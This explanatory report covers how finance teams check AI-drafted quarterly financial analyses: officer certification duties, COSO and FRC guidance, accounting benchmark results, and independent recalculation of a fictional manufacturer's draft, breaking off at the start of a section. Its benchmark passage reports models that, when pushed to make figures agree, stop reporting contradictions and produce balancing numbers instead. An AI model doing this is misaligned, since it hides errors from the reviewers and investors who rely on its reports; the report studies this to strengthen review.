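# Human review of AI-drafted quarterly financial analysis: recalculation, source checks, flagged estimates and escalation

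## What the quarterly analysis is and which rules govern it

A quarterly financial analysis is a short written account of how a company did over three months and why. The finance department writes it in the weeks after the quarter closes and sends it first to the chief financial officer (CFO). In some companies, an AI language model now writes the first version. In this report, "the draft" means that version before anyone has checked it.

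Most such analyses contain comparisons, ratios, explanations and comments on estimates. A comparison sets a figure beside the same figure from an earlier period, usually the same quarter of the previous year, because many businesses are seasonal. A ratio relates two figures. For example, gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold, and days sales outstanding expresses what customers owe as a number of days of sales. An explanation gives the cause of a change, such as a price rise or a lost customer. Comments on estimates deal with amounts that nobody can measure exactly when the quarter ends, such as how much of what customers owe will never be paid. A statement is a single figure, comparison, cause or judgement that a reviewer can check by itself, and one sentence may contain several statements.

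The CFO reads the analysis to understand the results and to find mistakes in the books, since an unexplained jump in a cost may be a wrong entry. Parts of the text then go into "management's discussion and analysis", the narrative section of the report that the company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for disclosure outside the financial statements, governs that section. Management must discuss material changes in the quarter's results and may compare the quarter with either the same quarter a year earlier or the one just before. The external auditors also use the analysis when they ask management about the changes and compare the answers with what they expected. An error in the draft can therefore mislead the CFO and the auditors, who are supposed to catch it, and can reach investors.

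### The accounting and audit terms

The figures come from the ledger, the company's record of its transactions sorted by account. A trial balance lists all ledger account balances at a given date, and accountants build the financial statements from it. Its total debits must equal its total credits, but they stay equal even if a clerk books a freight bill to the wrong account, so equal totals are weak evidence that the accounts are right. Revenue and cost accounts normally accumulate from the start of the financial year, so for a company on the calendar year, the third-quarter figure is the balance at 30 September minus the balance at 30 June. Checking that figure takes two trial balances, and comparing it with the same quarter a year earlier takes four.

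Some balances are accounting estimates, which are amounts that cannot be measured exactly and depend on a method, data and assumptions. The usual example is the allowance for credit losses, which reduces a company's receivables (what customers owe) by the amount the company does not expect to collect. Under US accounting rules, the company estimates losses over the whole life of the receivables, using past experience, current conditions and reasonable forecasts. Two competent accountants with the same data can arrive at different allowances without either making a mistake.

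Internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) is the set of procedures a company uses to provide reasonable assurance that its financial statements are reliable. Examples include a monthly bank reconciliation and a second signature on large ledger entries. Management assesses these controls once a year under section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that followed the Enron and WorldCom frauds. At larger companies, the auditor gives a separate opinion on them under section 404(b). Companies also maintain "disclosure controls and procedures", a wider set that covers everything in the filed reports, including the narrative.

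The quarterly analysis can fall under both disclosure controls and financial reporting controls. Disclosure controls cover text intended for management's discussion. But if the company uses the CFO's review of the analysis to help find errors in its accounts, that review is also a financial reporting control, and a draft by a language model may become part of the evidence that the control works. This is called reliance, and it raises the standard of evidence the company has to meet.

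An error is material if its size or nature would matter to a reasonable investor. The US Supreme Court put the test in terms of the "total mix" of information available to such an investor. Accountants often start from a percentage, commonly 5% of pre-tax income. In 1999 the SEC's staff accepted this as a first step but rejected it as a complete answer. A small error can still be material if it makes a loss look like a profit, hides a change in the earnings trend or keeps the company within the terms of a loan.

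Auditors review a quarterly report but audit the annual financial statements. In an audit, they test the records, for instance by inspecting documents and writing to customers to confirm balances, and they give an opinion with reasonable assurance that the statements are free of material misstatement. An interim review consists mostly of questions to management and comparisons of figures. The auditors express no opinion and report only whether they have become aware of any material change that the statements need. A CFO therefore cannot count on the quarterly review to catch errors in an unchecked draft, because the auditors do not do an audit's testing at that point in the year.

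### Who answers for the figures

Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and the CFO each sign a certification in every quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission, and that the financial statements "and other financial information included in this report" fairly present the company's condition and results in all material respects. That other information includes the growth rates and margins in management's discussion. The officers also accept responsibility for the disclosure controls and for ICFR, and confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses and about any fraud by people with an important role in those controls.

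Section 906 adds a shorter certification with criminal penalties. The same two officers state that the report complies fully with the reporting provisions of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and fairly presents the company's condition and results. An officer who signs knowing the statement is false faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. The limits rise to $5 million and twenty years if the false certification is wilful.

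Using AI changes none of this. Both sections apply to named officers, and neither makes an exception for work an officer has delegated, whether to a junior analyst, an outside firm or software. The words "to my knowledge" protect a CFO who did not know that the AI draft contained a made-up cause less than they might seem to, because the same officer also certifies the controls meant to catch such problems, and those controls have a gap if nobody checks the draft.

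Auditors are in a similar position. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the United Kingdom's audit regulator, announced its guidance on AI tools in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). It wrote that "the human auditor is always accountable" and that the guidance did not change this.

### Quarterly reporting as of December 2026

US public companies still have to report every quarter. They file Form 10-Q for each of the first three quarters of the financial year, and the annual report on Form 10-K covers the fourth. Most companies whose publicly held shares are worth $75 million or more have 40 days from the end of the quarter to file the 10-Q, and the rest have 45.

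The SEC has proposed making quarterly reporting optional. Under the proposal, published for comment in May, a company could file semiannual reports on a new Form 10-S instead of 10-Qs (SEC, 2026). The comment period ran until 6 July. The choice would generally hold for a full financial year, and the certifications would stay in place (Alston & Bird, 2026). Companies would have 40 or 45 days from the end of the first half-year to file the new form, the same limits as for a 10-Q now (American Legal Blogger, *SEC Proposes Optional Semi-Annual Reporting Regime*, 2026).

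The SEC argues that the proposal would save companies compliance costs and management time, and that more of them would go public or stay public. Four Wharton School faculty members argue in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (24 November 2026) that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

The SEC's semiannual reporting proposal was still open on 22 November, when Legal 500's *What Public Companies Need To Know* (2026) listed it among the agency's current proposals. Earlier that month, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for auditors of US public companies, had proposed a change that could make it easier for companies on a semiannual schedule to raise capital (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Floats Change That Could Aid Semiannual Reporting*). In *The SEC's Public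 Company Agenda* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman expects final rules from the SEC's current disclosure programme in early 2027 and doubts that all the reforms will outlast the present administration.

Even if the SEC adopts the rule, few finance departments could stop analysing their quarters. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, notes that the company alone decides how often it holds earnings calls and issues earnings releases, and that the proposal doesn't change this. Speakers at the conference that Legal 500 covers expected companies that often raise capital to still need auditor-reviewed quarterly figures, and they mentioned loan terms and insider trading windows as further reasons to keep the quarterly schedule. The third quarter falls in the second half of the year, which a semiannual reporter would cover only in its annual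 report. A company could still announce its third-quarter results in a press release, but without a 10-Q it would have no officers' certifications to go with them. An error in an AI-written draft would then face fewer checks before reaching investors than it does today.

A separate SEC proposal, also from May 2026, would change which companies need an auditor's opinion on ICFR under section 404(b). According to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*, the threshold for the top category of filer would rise from $700 million to $2 billion of public float (the market value of the shares in outside hands), and companies below it would generally be exempt. The SEC estimates that about 81% of reporting companies would be exempt, though they account for only some 6.5% of the market's total float. The exemption would not change management's own assessment under section 404(a). At most companies, management's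 checks on an AI-written draft would therefore matter more, because no outside auditor would be giving an opinion on whether they work.

### The two guidance documents

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the rules on Form 10-Q don't specify how a finance team should check text from a language model. Two documents from early 2026 come closest, but neither is law.

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) is the one written for companies. COSO is the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a private initiative of five American bodies that represent accounting academics, certified public accountants, financial executives, management accountants and internal auditors. It released the document on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. Three accounting professors,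 a managing director at the audit firm EY and a finance director at Meta wrote it. The document applies COSO's general framework of 2013, which has five components and seventeen principles of internal control, to eight things that generative AI does in a business. "Draft analyses" appear under the fifth, alongside forecasts. Another entry describes AI agents that pull trial balance data, run reconciliations and analyses, and compile a package for human review, which is close to the whole quarterly process.

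COSO has no power to make rules, and its 2026 document carries a notice that the contents are general information and may differ from regulators' views. The document still matters in practice because SEC rules require management to assess internal control over financial reporting against a recognised framework, and most US companies use COSO's. A finance team that follows the document is therefore extending a system it already runs, but it cannot claim that the SEC has endorsed any particular control in the document.

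The FRC published its own guidance, *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), on 30 March. "Agentic" systems pursue a goal over several steps with some autonomy, rather than answering one instruction at a time. The FRC describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator, and says that it codifies good practice and does not respond to failings found in audits. It is written for audit firms' central technical teams, who build AI tools and write the methods for using them. RPC's *The risks and rewards of AI* calls the guidance non-prescriptive. The guidance leaves how much checking a tool needs to professional judgement, and the accompanying examples include summarising board minutes and reviewing contracts for revenue testing.

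The second document comes from the FRC, a British regulator, and addresses auditors, so it applies less directly to an American manufacturer. It is still useful because it explains in more detail than COSO how a language model's output goes wrong and where a human check belongs in the process. Those questions are much the same for a company's own reviewers and its auditors. However, a recommendation made for audit evidence may be too strict or too lenient for an internal draft, so it needs some adapting.

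### How far companies already draft with AI

There is good evidence that finance teams use language models for this work, but little evidence on how many do. COSO describes teams in finance and other functions that experiment with AI assistants, automate reconciliations and generate analyses. In one illustration, a communications department drafts quarterly shareholder letters with an AI assistant and finds unpublished internal forecasts in one of the drafts. The descriptions are observations by experienced practitioners and academics, and the illustration is a teaching case, so they show that the practice is familiar but don't measure how common it is.

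The available percentages don't measure how many companies draft their quarterly analysis with a model. Deloitte, which sells advice on AI governance, reports that 25% of organisations have a fully implemented AI governance programme and 21% have a mature model for governing autonomous agents. A company without a governance programme may or may not be using a model to draft its quarterly analysis. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026) mentions that PwC and Deloitte are adopting agentic AI to analyse financial statements, but this doesn't show what their clients do.

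Any survey would probably undercount AI use. COSO warns of "shadow AI", tools that employees use without formal approval. Drafting a few paragraphs about a quarter is one of the easiest uses for such tools, so a CFO may be reading AI-written analysis without knowing it.

### The worked example

The example is a fictional manufacturer in the third quarter of 2026, which runs for 92 days from 1 July to 30 September. If the company has 40 days to file, its Form 10-Q is due on 9 November. The figures are in millions of dollars.

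| | Third quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 240.0 | 220.0 |
| Cost of sales | 156.0 | 140.8 |
| – materials | 98.4 | 88.0 |
| – freight | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| – other | 48.0 | 44.0 |
| Operating expenses | 60.0 | 57.2 |
| Operating income | 24.0 | 22.0 |
| Interest | 2.0 | |
| Pre-tax income | 22.0 | |
| Gross receivables at quarter end | 128.0 | |

Cost of sales is the direct cost of the goods sold. Operating expenses are the other costs of running the business, such as selling and administration. Gross receivables are the total customers owe before any allowance for credit losses. The example needs no prior-year figures for the last three lines.

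The company expects pre-tax income of $88.0 million for the full year. Under US accounting rules, whether an error in a quarter is material depends on its size relative to estimated income for the full year and its effect on the trend of earnings. Five per cent of the full-year figure is $4.4 million, while 5% of the quarter's pre-tax income is $1.1 million. An error between those amounts would be small relative to the year but large relative to the quarter, and someone would have to decide how to handle it.

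The language model's draft has four sentences. They include comparisons with the previous year, a cause, a ratio and a judgement on an estimate:

1. "Revenue rose 8.4% to $240.0m."
2. "Gross margin fell 1.0% to 35.0%, driven by freight costs."
3. "Days sales outstanding were 48."
4. "The allowance for credit losses is adequate at $3.2m."

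## The errors language models make in financial analysis

The draft's four sentences are fluent, but that is no evidence that they are right. A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, and a wrong percentage can fit a sentence as well as the correct one. The FRC sorts the resulting errors into five kinds: hallucinations, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. It traces them to four limits: models reproduce patterns in language without understanding them; they learn only from their training data; they can store only so many patterns and weigh only so much information at once; and they can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, known as the context window.

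### The five kinds of deficient output

A hallucination is information that the model has made up. The 8.4% revenue growth in the draft could be one, because revenue rose from $220.0m to $240.0m, which is 9.1%. The model can produce a plausible percentage without calculating it, and it can make up references to nonexistent documents in the same way. Nobody can tell from the sentence alone whether the model invented the 8.4% or calculated it from the wrong data.

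An omission leaves out something the reader needs. Suppose that $2.0m of the manufacturer's operating expenses had been a one-off legal settlement. Operating income rose by 9%, from $22.0m to $24.0m, but without the settlement it would have risen by 18%. A draft that doesn't mention the settlement may contain no false sentence and still give the CFO a poor basis for judging the next quarter. The model may have left it out because the relevant record didn't fit into the context window, or because it gave the record little weight among hundreds of others. A model may also omit important details if its instructions are vague. The FRC warns that a model told only to summarise a complex document may shorten every part by about the same amount, regardless of importance.

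Language models also omit points that any trained accountant would expect to see. In 2025, ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, tried several AI systems on audit planning. Microsoft's Copilot did not list revenue recognition as a risk, although the international auditing standard on fraud requires auditors to presume that it is one.

A distortion misrepresents the meaning or weight of information in the source. If the credit manager writes that a customer may never pay the $1.4m it owes, the draft may report that the customer "is paying more slowly". Both statements can be true, but only the first would make a CFO question an allowance of $3.2m. Models compress what they read and spread their attention unevenly, and they can easily lose a qualification or warning when they reduce a page to a sentence.

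Faulty reasoning means drawing a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. The FRC also counts overconfident conclusions as faulty reasoning. According to the draft, freight costs drove the fall in gross margin. Freight was 4.0% of revenue in both quarters, so it can't have lowered the margin. Materials rose from 40.0% to 41.0% of revenue, which accounts for the whole fall. The mistake is easy to make because freight did rise by $0.8m and companies often blame it for weak margins, but the model didn't test that explanation.

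An inconsistency is an unjustified conflict within the output or with earlier output. The draft puts days sales outstanding at 48, the result for a 90-day quarter, but a table further down could show 49, the result for the actual 92 days. The model generates each passage separately, and by the second it may use a different convention or no longer have the first in its context window. Changing tools between quarters can cause a similar problem. The systems ICAEW tried gave widely varying figures for materiality.

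### How a small error grows

A system that drafts the analysis may extract balances, calculate ratios, look for causes and then write the text, with each step using the results of the one before.

Suppose that in the first step a model reads last year's cost of sales as $138.8m when the ledger has $140.8m, an error of 1.4%. Every later calculation is correct, but the second step uses the wrong figure, so last year's gross margin comes out as 36.9% instead of 36.0%. The fall to 35.0% then appears to be 1.9 percentage points instead of 1.0. In the third step, the model looks for causes of the fall. Higher material costs explain 1.0 point, and the model may attribute the other 0.9 to something that never happened. In the fourth step, it turns this explanation into a paragraph about a cost problem.

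The FRC calls this amplification and describes two related risks. Information can change a little at each step, as in a summary of a summary, even if every component works correctly. One component can also misinterpret another's output, for instance by treating amounts in thousands as millions. In a system where a model manages the whole task, the instruction can drift because the model repeatedly condenses it to save space. The FRC's remedies include cutting unnecessary steps and reviewing results before later steps build on them.

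The number of steps in an analysis affects how likely it is to contain an error. If each step is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that *n* steps contain no error is 0.98 to the power *n*, or 82% for ten steps and 67% for twenty. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent and a later step sometimes corrects an earlier one.

Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes AccountingBench, a 2025 test by the research team Penrose Labs. Models closed the monthly books of a real software company, using a year of its data, and Penrose compared the results with those of a certified public accountant. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's, but the results then worsened. Each monthly close starts from the previous month's balances,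 so uncorrected errors carry forward. The test covered one company and the models of 2025, but a quarter contains three closes, so an accurate first close is weak evidence that the third will be accurate.

### Questions on company filings and other analyst work

GPT-4 averaged 85.1% on exams for four professional accounting qualifications in 2023, but language models score much lower when they have to find the relevant figures themselves and carry them through several steps.

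Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) tests language models on the work of a junior investment analyst, using 927 questions about public company filings. Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, reports scores on 450 of the questions, which it keeps private. The models can search filings and the web, use a calculator and take up to two hours per question. Three language models grade the answers, using several weighted checks for each question. Some checks are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers that a satisfactory answer must contain. An answer that fails a dealbreaker gets no credit, while other answers can earn partial credit.

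LLM Reference's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the top scorer in mid-October 2026, with 65.4%. The best score in June was 57.86%. The October score is only slightly higher than the 64.37% that Claude Opus 4.7 reached in May on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026), but that earlier version had easier questions.

In the June results, the top models scored above 70% on earnings analysis, which compares a company's results with forecasts and guidance. They scored 45–50% on questions that required adjusted figures or comparisons between companies, and at most 23% on financial modelling. When Vals AI required an answer to pass every check, scores fell by 11 to 13 points and no model reached 46%. A similar gap in October would mean the leading model answers a little over half of the questions without a fault.

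In one answer that Vals AI published, the model calculated the correct figures but gave an unusable conclusion. The question was whether the health insurer Centene had to pay policyholders a rebate for 2020 or 2025, which depends on how much of its premium income it spent on medical care. The model calculated 86.2% and 91.9%, then answered yes for individual states and no for the company as a whole. The answer key accepts only "no", so the response scored 60. The model's distinction was reasonable, since US insurers work out these rebates state by state, but a CFO who asked the question would still have to decide which answer applies.

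Messy spreadsheets make financial analysis harder for language models. *FINCH* (2025) tests models on 172 workflows, with 384 tasks, drawn from the real files of the energy company Enron and several financial institutions. The strongest model, GPT 5.1 Pro, passed 38.4% of the workflows, according to Paper Notes' *Finch*. That model is about a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

Few tests compare models with people on a complete report. In one, Deep FinResearch Bench, professional analysts' reports scored 2.84 on a four-point quality scale and the AI systems' reports scored 2.31. These figures come from *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a guide by AllMind, which sells research software.

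### Bookkeeping and the monthly close

The task closest to a quarterly analysis is variance analysis, in which the model compares actual results with a budget or an earlier period and explains the differences. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 160 tasks, of which 28 are variance analysis and the rest cover reconciliations, data entry, and schedules and accruals. All are set at the end of a month in ten invented companies. Accounting experts wrote about 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each task, and a language model graded the answers. Its grades matched human experts' grades 97.1% of the time.

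Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best overall result, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led on variance analysis with 57.2%. Completely correct answers were much rarer. In eight attempts at each task, no model got more than 21.5% of the tasks fully right at least once. No model got more than 2.6% fully right all eight times, so one good draft is weak evidence that the next run will be as good.

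Benchek and colleagues also classified the failures of the three best models. Reasoning errors made up 59–79% of them, depending on the model, and failures to find information or follow instructions made up about a quarter. A working environment modelled on the one at Ramp, a finance software company, raised average scores by only 1.2 percentage points, so better software around the model is unlikely to remove most of these errors. The experts had planted contradictions in the companies' files, which probably makes the tasks harder than those in an ordinary month-end close.

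DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) has far better results. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, tested models on 101 invented tasks in October. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Neon shared the top score of 91.1%, and Argon passed 86.1% of the tasks in all three runs. The tasks are short and usually include the figures the model needs. In one, the model receives receivables of $250,000, a loss rate of 3% and an existing allowance of $4,500, and must calculate the adjustment, which is $3,000. In a real company, the difficult part would be deciding whether 3% is right. The scoring is also more lenient, since a score of 0.8 out of 1 counts as a pass on most tasks.

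The results of DualEntry's test and *APEX-Accounting* are compatible. Models are reliable on many small tasks when given all the facts, but much less reliable when they must find the facts, connect them and decide which ones matter. Quarterly analysis involves more of the second kind of work.

Models often choose the wrong account. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) tested twelve models on 118 crypto-asset transactions from seven real organisations. The models had to reproduce the journal entry each organisation had posted, including the accounts debited and credited and the amounts. The best average score was 77.43%, from Gemini 3.7 Flash. In the best of three attempts, the amounts matched 97.8% of the time, but the account that determined the treatment was right only 56.3% of the time. A typical task offered 569 accounts. Crypto-assets are an unusual area of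 accounting, and the answer key is what each organisation posted, even if another treatment was defensible. The pattern still matters for a manufacturer, because posting a freight bill to the materials account leads to the wrong explanation of the margin even when the amount is right.

The tasks supplied most of the amounts that models got right, so the high share of correct amounts doesn't show that models calculate reliably. Herambourg, Siuda and Smietanska (2025) gave 500 everyday calculation tasks from finance and other fields to five leading models, which got 45–63% of them right. Rounding caused 35% of the errors and miscalculation 33%. Newer models with a calculator probably do better, and the FRC recommends giving models such tools.

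Models can get totals wrong even when the entries behind them are right. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts, and asked for the journal entries and the final balance sheet. In 480 of the 710 cases, the answer is a correct balance sheet, and the best model, GPT-5, got about 46% of these exactly right. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the correct balance sheet in 47.3% of cases when the researchers ran them through an ordinary ledger program, but the balance sheet the model wrote itself was correct in 6.7%. A program should therefore calculate the totals.

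### Unsupported entries that make accounts agree

In accounting, a plug is an amount entered without a supporting document to make two totals match, instead of finding out why they differ. In the worked example, a model might misread materials as $96.4m, which is $2.0m too low, and then report other costs of sales as $50.0m, which is $2.0m too high. The parts would still add up to $156.0m, so checking the total would not reveal either error. But the report would attribute most of the cost increase that explains the lower margin to "other" instead of materials.

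*FinBalance* provides indirect evidence that models tend to make this kind of error. In its remaining 230 cases, the documents contradict each other, for instance because an invoice's total doesn't match its line items. The correct response is to report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. In 1,380 attempts, the six models recognised that something was wrong 1,110 times, so they missed about one contradiction in five.

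Tumpati and colleagues then showed each model the differences between its balance sheet and the one its own entries implied, and let it revise its answer once. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in the three models they report. But the rate at which the models identified contradictions fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash, though the Gemini drop could be chance. The researchers think a list of differences pushes a model to reconcile the figures when it should report the conflict.

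This part of the experiment had only 23 contradictory cases, so the drop for Claude Haiku 4.5 comes to about twelve cases. It also measured missed contradictions, not plugs specifically. Even so, a finance team that tells a model to "make the accounts agree" probably puts it under the same pressure. A safer instruction is to list every unexplained difference and leave it open.

### What the test scores leave out

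Tests on public filings may overstate the models' accuracy, because the filings may be in their training data. Vals AI keeps its test questions private, but the filings are public. The same problem affects tests of error detection. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) altered some figures in machine-readable, tagged annual reports from 43 large US companies and tested whether models could tell if the statements were still consistent. A model trained on the original report might recognise a changed figure from memory without checking anything. It could not do this with a company's own ledger for the quarter that has just ended, because that ledger was not in its training data.

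Invented companies avoid this problem, but their records are tidier than real ones. The documents in *FinBalance* have clean text, while real documents have missing pages, handwriting and several spellings of the same supplier. The trouble with choosing accounts in *Crypto Accounting Bench* suggests that a company's own habits matter too.

The scores also can't be converted into an error rate for a draft. A score of 57.2% on variance analysis doesn't mean that 43% of the statements in an analysis are false, because the experts chose criteria that matter for demanding tasks, and a four-sentence draft is a simpler job. Fixed answer keys catch wrong numbers and missing facts better than they catch softened warnings, so these scores probably measure distortion least well. A company can learn more about its own error rate by having the model draft analyses of past quarters and comparing them with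 analyses it has already checked carefully.

### Which check fits which error

Different kinds of error need different checks. For example, recalculation finds a wrong growth rate but not a charge the draft omits. The table gives the most promising check for each kind, with two further rows for unsupported balancing entries and errors from earlier steps.

| Kind of error | Example | Check most likely to catch it |
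|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Revenue growth of 8.4% when the figures give 9.1% | Recalculate the figure from the trial balances. For a fact without a number, look for the record behind it. |
| Omission | No mention of a one-off legal settlement | Compare the draft with a list of the quarter's large and unusual entries that someone made without the model. |
| Distortion | "May never pay" becomes "is paying more slowly" | Read the statement beside the source passage. |
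| Faulty reasoning | Freight as the cause of the lower margin | Split the change into its parts, then ask the manager responsible for the cost. |
| Inconsistency | Days sales outstanding of 48 in the text and 49 in a table | Have a program compare every mention of the same figure, using one fixed definition. |
| Unsupported balancing entry | $2.0m too little in materials and $2.0m too much in "other" | Trace each part of the total to its ledger account and supporting documents. |
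| Error from an earlier step | Last year's cost of sales misread by $2.0m | Compare the extracted balances with the trial balances before the next step begins. |

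## Recalculating every figure independently

Independent recalculation means computing every figure in the draft again from the ledger, without using the model's output. It comes before the other checks because an explanation of a change is only worth reading if the change happened. A program can do most of the work, but a person has to decide what each figure means and what to do when two results differ.

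### Locking the data and listing the figures

The reviewer starts by exporting the trial balances that the draft depends on. For the manufacturer, there are four, dated 30 June and 30 September in both 2025 and 2026. The reviewer saves them as read-only files and records the export time and a version number. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, is also useful because it changes if anyone alters a single digit. If the accountants post a late entry, the reviewer exports the data again under a new version number and repeats the whole recalculation, since one entry can change several ratios.

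Next, the reviewer lists every figure in the draft, including those in tables and charts and those written as words, such as "doubled" or "flat". The list records each figure's value, unit, sign and period. *Show Your Work* (2026) tested ten small open models on reading figures from SEC filings. Of the models' 944 confident wrong answers, 57% had the wrong scale or unit and 30% came from another period or column of the right line. A reviewer who checked only that the digits appear somewhere in the filing would miss both kinds of error. Larger models probably make fewer such mistakes, but recording the unit and period takes little time.

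### Writing down the ratio definitions

The finance team should write down each ratio's formula before anyone calculates it, including which accounts go into it and how many days the period has, because these choices change the result. For example, the manufacturer had closing gross receivables of $128.0m and revenue of $240.0m for the quarter. Its days sales outstanding is 49.1 using the quarter's actual 92 days, 48.0 using 90 days, and 48.7 using a quarter of a 365-day year. Deducting the $3.2m allowance from receivables and using 92 days gives 47.8.

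The draft's 48 comes from a 90-day quarter, but 47.8 also rounds to 48, so a reviewer who infers the definition from the answer can easily pick the wrong one. Applying annual formulas to quarterly figures causes larger errors. *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the ratio for annual reports, using 365 days and the average of opening and closing receivables. A model that applied 365 days to one quarter's revenue would report about 195 days for the manufacturer, even if it used the closing balance.

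The definition should also specify the unit of any change. A margin is already a percentage, so its change can be stated in percentage points or as a percentage of the old margin, and the two figures differ widely.

### Calculating and comparing

The reviewer then computes each figure from the locked data, using tested code or a tested spreadsheet. A simple test is to run the code or spreadsheet on an earlier quarter whose results the team has already checked, then change one figure in that quarter's text and see whether the comparison finds the change. The calculation should keep full precision and round only the final result.

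The team has to decide in advance how large a difference it will accept. A simple, strict rule is to round the recalculated value to as many decimals as the draft shows and require the two to match. For a figure with one decimal, that allows a difference of 0.05 either way. One reasonable exception is a mismatch caused by rounded inputs. If reported revenue rose from $220.0m to $240.0m, rounding could have shifted each figure by up to $0.05m, so the true growth rate could be anywhere from 9.04% to 9.14%. A draft that says 9.1% may therefore differ from a recalculated 9.0% only because the model used rounded revenue. The reviewer can note that cause but should still correct the figure.

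Benchmarks for language models use very different tolerances, and the choice affects the measured error rates. Herambourg and colleagues asked for the balance on $50,000 after 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly, and marked $53,890.45 as wrong because the right answer is $53,892.27. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026), a study of a system that answers questions about company filings, accepted calculations within 0.1 or 1% of the exact value, so the same answer would have passed. Neither rule suits every figure in a quarterly analysis. One per cent of the manufacturer's revenue is $2.4m, more than twice 5% of its pre-tax income for the quarter ($1.1m).

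### Checking the totals

The reviewer also checks that the totals add up. Materials of $98.4m, freight of $9.6m and other costs of $48.0m must add up to cost of sales of $156.0m. Each change must equal this year's figure minus last year's, and the changes in revenue and costs must explain the change in operating income. Revenue rose by $20.0m, cost of sales by $15.2m and operating expenses by $2.8m, which leaves the $2.0m rise in operating income. Rounding alone can make the parts differ from the total by $0.1m, so the reviewer should use the unrounded balances. The reviewer must also leave out subtotals to avoid counting materials, freight and other costs twice. Every amount must agree with the financial statements that will go into the 10-Q.

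Software for some of these checks already exists. Companies file their statements in XBRL, a format that tags each number with its meaning and period, and XBRL US publishes open rules for finding inconsistencies. One rule compares a reported total with the sum of its parts, and another compares it with a breakdown, for example by business segment. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes an entry for a competition based on three of these rules. The program used no language model and processed 680 cases in 1.4 seconds. It got 95.3% of the final test cases right, where calculated values had to match exactly. The best entries reached 97.8%.

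The reviewer should settle every difference before anyone edits the text. Someone who edits first may spend time polishing the explanation of a change that never happened, and may then be reluctant to delete a good paragraph. A difference can come from an error in the draft, a different definition, a different version of the data or a mistake in the recalculation, and the reviewer should record which one it was. The reviewer should not widen the tolerance to make a difference disappear.

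### The manufacturer's draft

The four sentences of the draft contain six figures. The table shows the recalculation for five of them.

| Figure | Calculation from the locked data | Recalculated | Draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Balance at 30 September minus balance at 30 June | $240.0m | $240.0m | Agrees |
| Revenue growth | 240.0 / 220.0 − 1 | 9.1% | 8.4% | Wrong |
| Gross margin | (240.0 − 156.0) / 240.0 | 35.0% | 35.0% | Agrees |
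| Change in gross margin | 35.0% − 36.0% | Down 1.0 percentage point | "fell 1.0%" | Wrong unit |
| Days sales outstanding | 128.0 / 240.0 × 92 | 49.1 | 48 | Wrong |

For the $3.2m allowance, recalculation can confirm only that the ledger shows the same balance. It can't tell whether that amount is adequate.

The margin fell from 36.0% to 35.0%, which is one percentage point, or 2.8% of the earlier margin. A fall of 1.0%, as the draft states, would have left it at 35.6%, and gross profit would have been about $1.5m higher. Some readers will guess what the draft means because it also gives the new margin of 35.0%. But a reader who sees only the change, perhaps in a summary, would underestimate the fall by almost two-thirds.

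Even a small error in days sales outstanding matters because one day of the manufacturer's sales is worth $2.6m, and it matters most when comparing periods. If last year's figure used 92 days and this year's used 90, customers would seem to be paying about a day faster even if nothing had changed.

### What makes a recalculation independent

A recalculation is independent if its inputs, method and operator are all separate from those used for the draft. If the reviewer takes last year's revenue from the draft instead of the trial balances, an error in that revenue will go unnoticed. If the reviewer uses the right revenue and receivables but copies the model's formula, days sales outstanding will come out at 48 again, because the formula assumes a 90-day quarter. The operator matters because a person who told the model to use 90-day quarters will probably enter 90 in the spreadsheet as well.

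For that reason, the person who writes the model's instructions shouldn't also approve the recalculation. COSO recommends a similar separation between configuring an AI system and reviewing or approving its output. In a small finance department, this may mean asking a colleague from another team to check the definitions and the code.

Teams commonly organise the work in one of three ways: a person repeats the model's calculations, code does the calculations and the model only writes the text, or a second model checks the first.

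Having a person repeat the calculations is practical when there are only six figures to check. The person is a separate operator, and also uses separate inputs if they start from the ledger. With several hundred figures, the work becomes slow and tedious, and people have their own weaknesses as checkers.

### Letting code calculate and the model write

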